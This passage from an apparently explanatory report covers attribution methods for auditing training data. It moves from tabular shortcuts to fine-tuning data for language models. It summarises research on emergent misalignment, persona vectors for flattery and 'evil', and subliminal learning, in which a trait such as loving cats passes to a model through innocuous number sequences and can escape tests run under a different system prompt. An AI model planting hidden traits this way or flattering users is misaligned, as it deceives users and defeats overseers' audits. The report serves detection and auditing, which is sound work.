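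The next table compares this gap with how common tables with shortcuts were in each method's top 5%, relative to the whole corpus. A ratio of 1 means they were equally common in both. TracIn and TRAK are two other gradient-based methods.

| Method | Ratio of shortcut tables in the top 5% | Extra fall in AUC from targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1.60 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 | 0.023 |
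| TRAK | 1.10 | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 1.00 | −0.002 |

TracIn was better than influence functions at finding tables with shortcuts, but worse at finding tables whose removal affected the model. A supplier's rows may therefore contain the planted link even if the model learned it from other rows.

A method can give similar rankings each time it is run without identifying the data that matters most. Influence scores for individual tables had an average rank correlation of 0.85 between repeated runs, and combining the scores by type of provenance raised it to 0.91. The paper's introduction gives lower figures, 0.82 and 0.86. TracIn's scores were also fairly stable, at 0.80 for individual tables, yet removing its top 10% lowered AUC by only 0.002 more than random removal.

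*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that attribution scores may not reflect participants' true contributions even when the model's accuracy is unchanged, so high accuracy does not make the scores trustworthy.

The lender should therefore use row scores to choose which rows to investigate, then retrain without those rows and repeat the feature audit. If the referral code's score is still well above its level in the control models, the model is still learning to use it from the remaining rows.

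## Fine-tuning data for language models

Suppose the partner offers the lender 20,000 customer questions, each with a suggested answer, instead of loan records. The lender wants to use them to fine-tune an existing language model. The lender fine-tunes one copy of the model on its own trusted questions and answers and another copy on both sets, then compares what the two copies rely on.

Comparing feature scores is harder here because text has no columns. The referral code was in the same place in every row, but the tenth word of one question is unrelated to the tenth word of the next. The lender could average a word's scores wherever it appears, but the word's meaning depends on its context. "Interest" means a charge for borrowing in "What is the interest rate?" and a desire in "I have no interest in a loan".

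### Turning an answer into a number

Shapley values and LIME explain a number, but a language model produces a sequence of words. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, convert the answer into a number first. If the model reveals its probabilities, they use the average log probability of the original answer:

(1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

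Here x is the prompt with some parts removed, y_t is the t-th word of the original answer, and ℓ is its length. A sentence gets a high score if removing it makes the original answer much less probable. If the model returns only text, the method measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

Rankings based on log probabilities clearly differed from those based on similarity, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log probabilities when they are available. But in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought a similarity measure gave the more faithful explanations. People's impressions are therefore a poor guide for choosing between the two.

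To compare two models, the lender should score the same written answer with both. If the lender used each model's own answer, the scores could differ just because the answers did.

### The cost of scoring a long prompt

Each sample needs a new run of the language model. For a 1,000-word prompt, 2,000 samples mean processing up to two million words, yet they are enough for only two random orders in a Shapley calculation. Each order adds the words one at a time, which takes 999 runs, plus the runs on the empty and full prompts that both orders share.

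Scoring sentences instead of words takes fewer runs. If the prompt has 50 sentences of 20 words each, two orderings of the sentences take 100 runs. The table assumes one second per run.

| Unit scored | Runs per prompt | Time for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 2,000 | 23 days |
| Sentence | 100 | 28 hours |

With thirty models, as in the loan audit, the totals would be almost two years for words and 35 days for sentences. The lender could instead use all 2,000 runs on sentences, which would allow 40 orders and make the sampling error about 4.5 times smaller.

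Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words. In the example, scoring the 50 sentences in two orders takes 100 runs. Splitting one sentence leaves 49 sentences and 20 words to score, which takes another 138 runs. The total is 238 runs instead of 2,000.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes another way to score a sentence, by averaging the scores of its words. It notes that removal-based methods can also alter whole sentences directly, which takes fewer model runs than scoring each word. Averaging can also hide a decisive word. If one word in a 20-word sentence scores 0.4 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.02.

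Short inputs also take many model runs to explain. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested language models on financial records written as text, including a loan repayment dataset with 21 features. With four random orders and five background draws, SHAP needed about 440 runs per loan. KernelSHAP would have needed about five times as many.

### Current methods and how well they work

Several methods need fewer model runs because they remove only neighbouring parts of the prompt together. *llmSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values within a sliding window and stores the model's responses for reuse. With 50 sentences and a window of five that moves one sentence at a time, there are 46 windows with 32 combinations each, or 1,472 in total. Only 752 of these are different, so storing responses nearly halves the number of runs. However, the method never removes two sentences that are far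 apart at the same time, so if both contain the same information, each may seem unimportant.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a similar Shapley method and a version of LIME that alters only a few units at a time. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each input first and measured how much the output changed. A larger change means the scores identified more influential text.

| Summarisation model, on news articles from XSUM | Standard SHAP for text | One unit at a time | Shapley version | LIME version |
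|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |

For the smaller model, DistilBart, removing one sentence or phrase at a time did almost as well as the more complex methods, so the choice of units may have mattered more than the formula. This was not true of Flan-UL2. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has since applied the Shapley version to three models with seven to eight billion parameters.

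A single score per word cannot describe how words work together. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) runs the language model on randomly masked prompts, fits decision trees to the results, and extracts the important combinations of words from the trees. The paper measures faithfulness with R², which is 1 if an explanation predicts the model's output on masked prompts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than the average output. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model with one score per word.

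SPEX, an earlier method, needed about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five features among 100. ProxySPEX produces equally faithful explanations with about a tenth as many runs. The tests used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n runs for an input with n features, which would be about 20,000 to 80,000 runs for 1,000 words and about 560 to 2,260 for 50 sentences.

Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that SHAP's R² was below zero on such inputs. This is not entirely fair to SHAP, because Shapley values divide up one output and are not designed to predict every masked one. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when all ten words of a sentence are present. Each word's Shapley value is correctly 0.1, but adding the values for five words predicts 0.5 when the true output is 0. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises a different test of SPEX, which compared its combinations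 of features with a flat list of words that people had marked as relevant.

Removing words can also produce text unlike anything a customer would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) therefore has a language model fill each gap with fluent text. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) warns that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the answer even when the meaning is almost the same. Its method uses about 1,024 altered prompts per explanation. To reduce computation on long prompts, *Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a proxy model to choose which parts to alter.

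*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic problem. A language model may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the prompt, so removing words from the prompt may change nothing. Suppose training on the partner's answers makes the assistant flatter every customer. The flattery comes from the model's parameters, not from any word in the question, so the lender needs to score something other than words.

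### From words to concepts

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + …

Here h is the list of activations, d_j is a direction, and z_j is how strongly that direction is active. For any one word, most of the z values are zero. To name a direction, a person or another language model reads the passages where the direction is most active. One direction might be active whenever a text mentions debt collection, whatever words the text uses. A concept feature like this is more like a table column, because it has roughly the same meaning in every text and the lender can average its scores.

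Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used concept features to predict which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They had 49,832 discharge notes, about 1,830 of them for patients who died. Their autoencoder had 8,192 features, with at most 64 active per word. A language model labelled each feature three times. If all three labels described an artefact unrelated to mortality, such as formatting, the researchers subtracted that feature from the activations. They also fine-tuned the layers above.

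The table gives the AUC for one type of autoencoder.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | Artefact concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

Suppression helped in three of the four cases, but in the first it was hardly better than deleting the artefacts from the text. The test notes came from the same hospital as the training notes, so a real shortcut would still have worked on them. The results therefore do not show whether suppression improves performance at other hospitals, which is its main purpose.

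Mu and Chen scored the remaining concepts. A concept's score is its activation multiplied by how fast the prediction changes along the concept's direction, summed over the words of the note. This approximates the effect of removing the concept. On 30 notes, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.976 with the exact effects. Scoring the whole test set took about six minutes. Palliative care had one of the largest scores towards predicting death, and being able to walk independently had one of the largest against it.

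Like the three classical methods, this method changes a feature and checks whether the output changes. However, it removes concepts one at a time, so it can miss two concepts that duplicate each other, a problem that Shapley values reduce. It also requires access to the model's activations, and its users have to trust the labels. Mu and Chen's model is a classifier, so they did not have to turn generated text into a number.

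### How training examples change a concept's role

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how fine-tuning examples affect a model's refusal of harmful requests. They fitted a linear regression that uses 75 concept features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is to begin its answer with "I can't". Like LIME, this method approximates a complex model with a simple one, but the regression covers thousands of real prompts instead of altered copies of one prompt.

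They then took one small training step on each of 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones, and calculated how the regression's coefficients would change. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and requests about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and requests about copyright.

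These effects describe the regression better than they describe the model, because the regression correctly predicted whether the model would refuse only 64% to 70% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 50% to 68% of the time.

The researchers also removed examples that mainly affected the wrong concepts and fine-tuned the model again. The table gives the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

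| Model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Examples removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Human review improved accuracy by 4.5 points, or nine prompts out of 200, while automatic removal improved it by only one prompt. Habibi and colleagues used a single random seed and did not compare their removals with random ones, so the gain may not be due to their method. For now, the method is better suited to choosing examples for people to read than to deleting them automatically.

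Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapted influence functions to concepts. Ordinary influence functions estimate how a training example affects the loss on one test answer. The best matches often share its wording rather than the behaviour of interest. Concept Influence instead estimates the effect on a concept's activation:

∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here v is the concept's direction, a is the model's activations on a test prompt, and z is the training example. The Hessian H has the same role as in the ordinary formula.

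The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly on other subjects. They fine-tuned two language models on datasets in which half the examples contained harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". The researchers then ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models.

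Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions in every domain. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. With the insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and training on a selected subset gave a score about ten times higher. A small part of a dataset can therefore cause most of the harm, and the rest can dilute it.

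### Predicting a trait before training

The methods above that link training examples to a trait can be slow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which can flag examples before any fine-tuning. To compute one, they prompt a model to display a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it. The vector is the model's average activations in the first case minus those in the second (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the vector for "evil" to a model's activations induces misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it suppresses that behaviour.

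To screen an example, the lender compares the suggested answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given anyway:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The projection difference is the suggested answer's score on a vector minus the score of the model's own answer. If the suggested answer scores 5 on the flattery vector and the model's own answer scores 2, the difference of 3 suggests that training would make the model more flattering. If both answers scored 5, training on the example would change the model little. A faster version, the vector filter, uses only the suggested answer's score, so it gives both cases the same score.

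Kowal and colleagues showed that both are simplified versions of Concept Influence and timed them on 1,000 examples. The last column shows these times scaled up to the size of the partner's file.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 6.5 hours |
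| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 6.5 hours |

The times for the last two exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider.

The fast methods worked well when the training examples resembled the bad behaviour, as harmful opinions do. They were less reliable on wrong mathematics, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is understandable, because a wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour, even if training on it makes a model behave worse.

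They did better on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Training on all of its English text raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of the difference in "evil" scores could come from using less data, since that score generally rose with the amount of training.

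A later test was less encouraging. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of writing training texts that teach a model false facts. Each of its eight persona vectors identified its own trait perfectly on held-out examples, but only the one for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) distinguished the two kinds of text for all seven facts. The differences were 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, which the paper does not consider a clear sign of misalignment. It also notes that the method detects only traits chosen in advance.

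*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) makes its predictions after fine-tuning instead. It compares how often a trait appears in answers on the subject of the training data with how often it appears in answers on other subjects. When both rates were converted to positions on a bell curve, the relationship between them was often a straight line. If the line had a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1, a trait that appears in 50% of answers about loans would appear in 16% of answers on other subjects, and one that appears in 84% would appear in 42%. The slope depends on which layers the training changes, so the lender would have to estimate it for its own set-up.

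### When the data shows no sign of the trait

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
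2. Discard any response that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student may then say "cat" much more often than before. Feature attribution cannot explain this change from the training data, because no number in it means "cat". It cannot explain the change from the question either, because the word "animal" affects the answers of both the baseline and candidate models, not just the one that prefers cats.

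The signal may be a slight change in how often the teacher chooses each number. Suppose 7 makes up 10% of an ordinary teacher's digits and 10.5% of the cat-loving teacher's. In a row of 30 digits, the expected number of 7s rises from 3 to 3.15, which nobody would notice. Over 10,000 rows, the difference is about nine standard errors. The lender could detect the difference by comparing the data with digits from the same teacher without the trait, but would still not know that it had anything to do with cats.

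Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others that traced the effect to the few positions where the trait changes the teacher's choice of digit. Leaving those digits out of training removed the effect. Scoring each digit could therefore locate them, but a person reading them would see only ordinary numbers.

The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. It appeared with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of adjustments. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters.

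It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. The table shows how often students mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
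| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A lender could miss the trait almost entirely if it tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. In further tests with cats and eagles, applying LoRA's adjustments only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect. A Shapley score that covered the system prompt might therefore assign some credit to "Qwen", but the lender could not learn from it what the trait was or which rows had produced it.

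Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA, but they tested only open models. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. The evidence on open models is also mixed. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found one in a Llama model. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the effect 1.3 times as strong in that model and 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model. Hadley and Gultepe take this as a sign that the trait passes through details of the parameters unrelated to meaning.

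Hadley and Gultepe also found a possible way to detect it. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a direction to its activations, and the gradients from training on the teacher's data correlated with that direction. The lender could compare the gradients from the partner's data with persona vectors, but it would have to guess which traits to check.

The lender can also ask which model wrote the partner's answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, so fine-tuning a different model should reduce the risk. Some risk remains, because the paper also cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.
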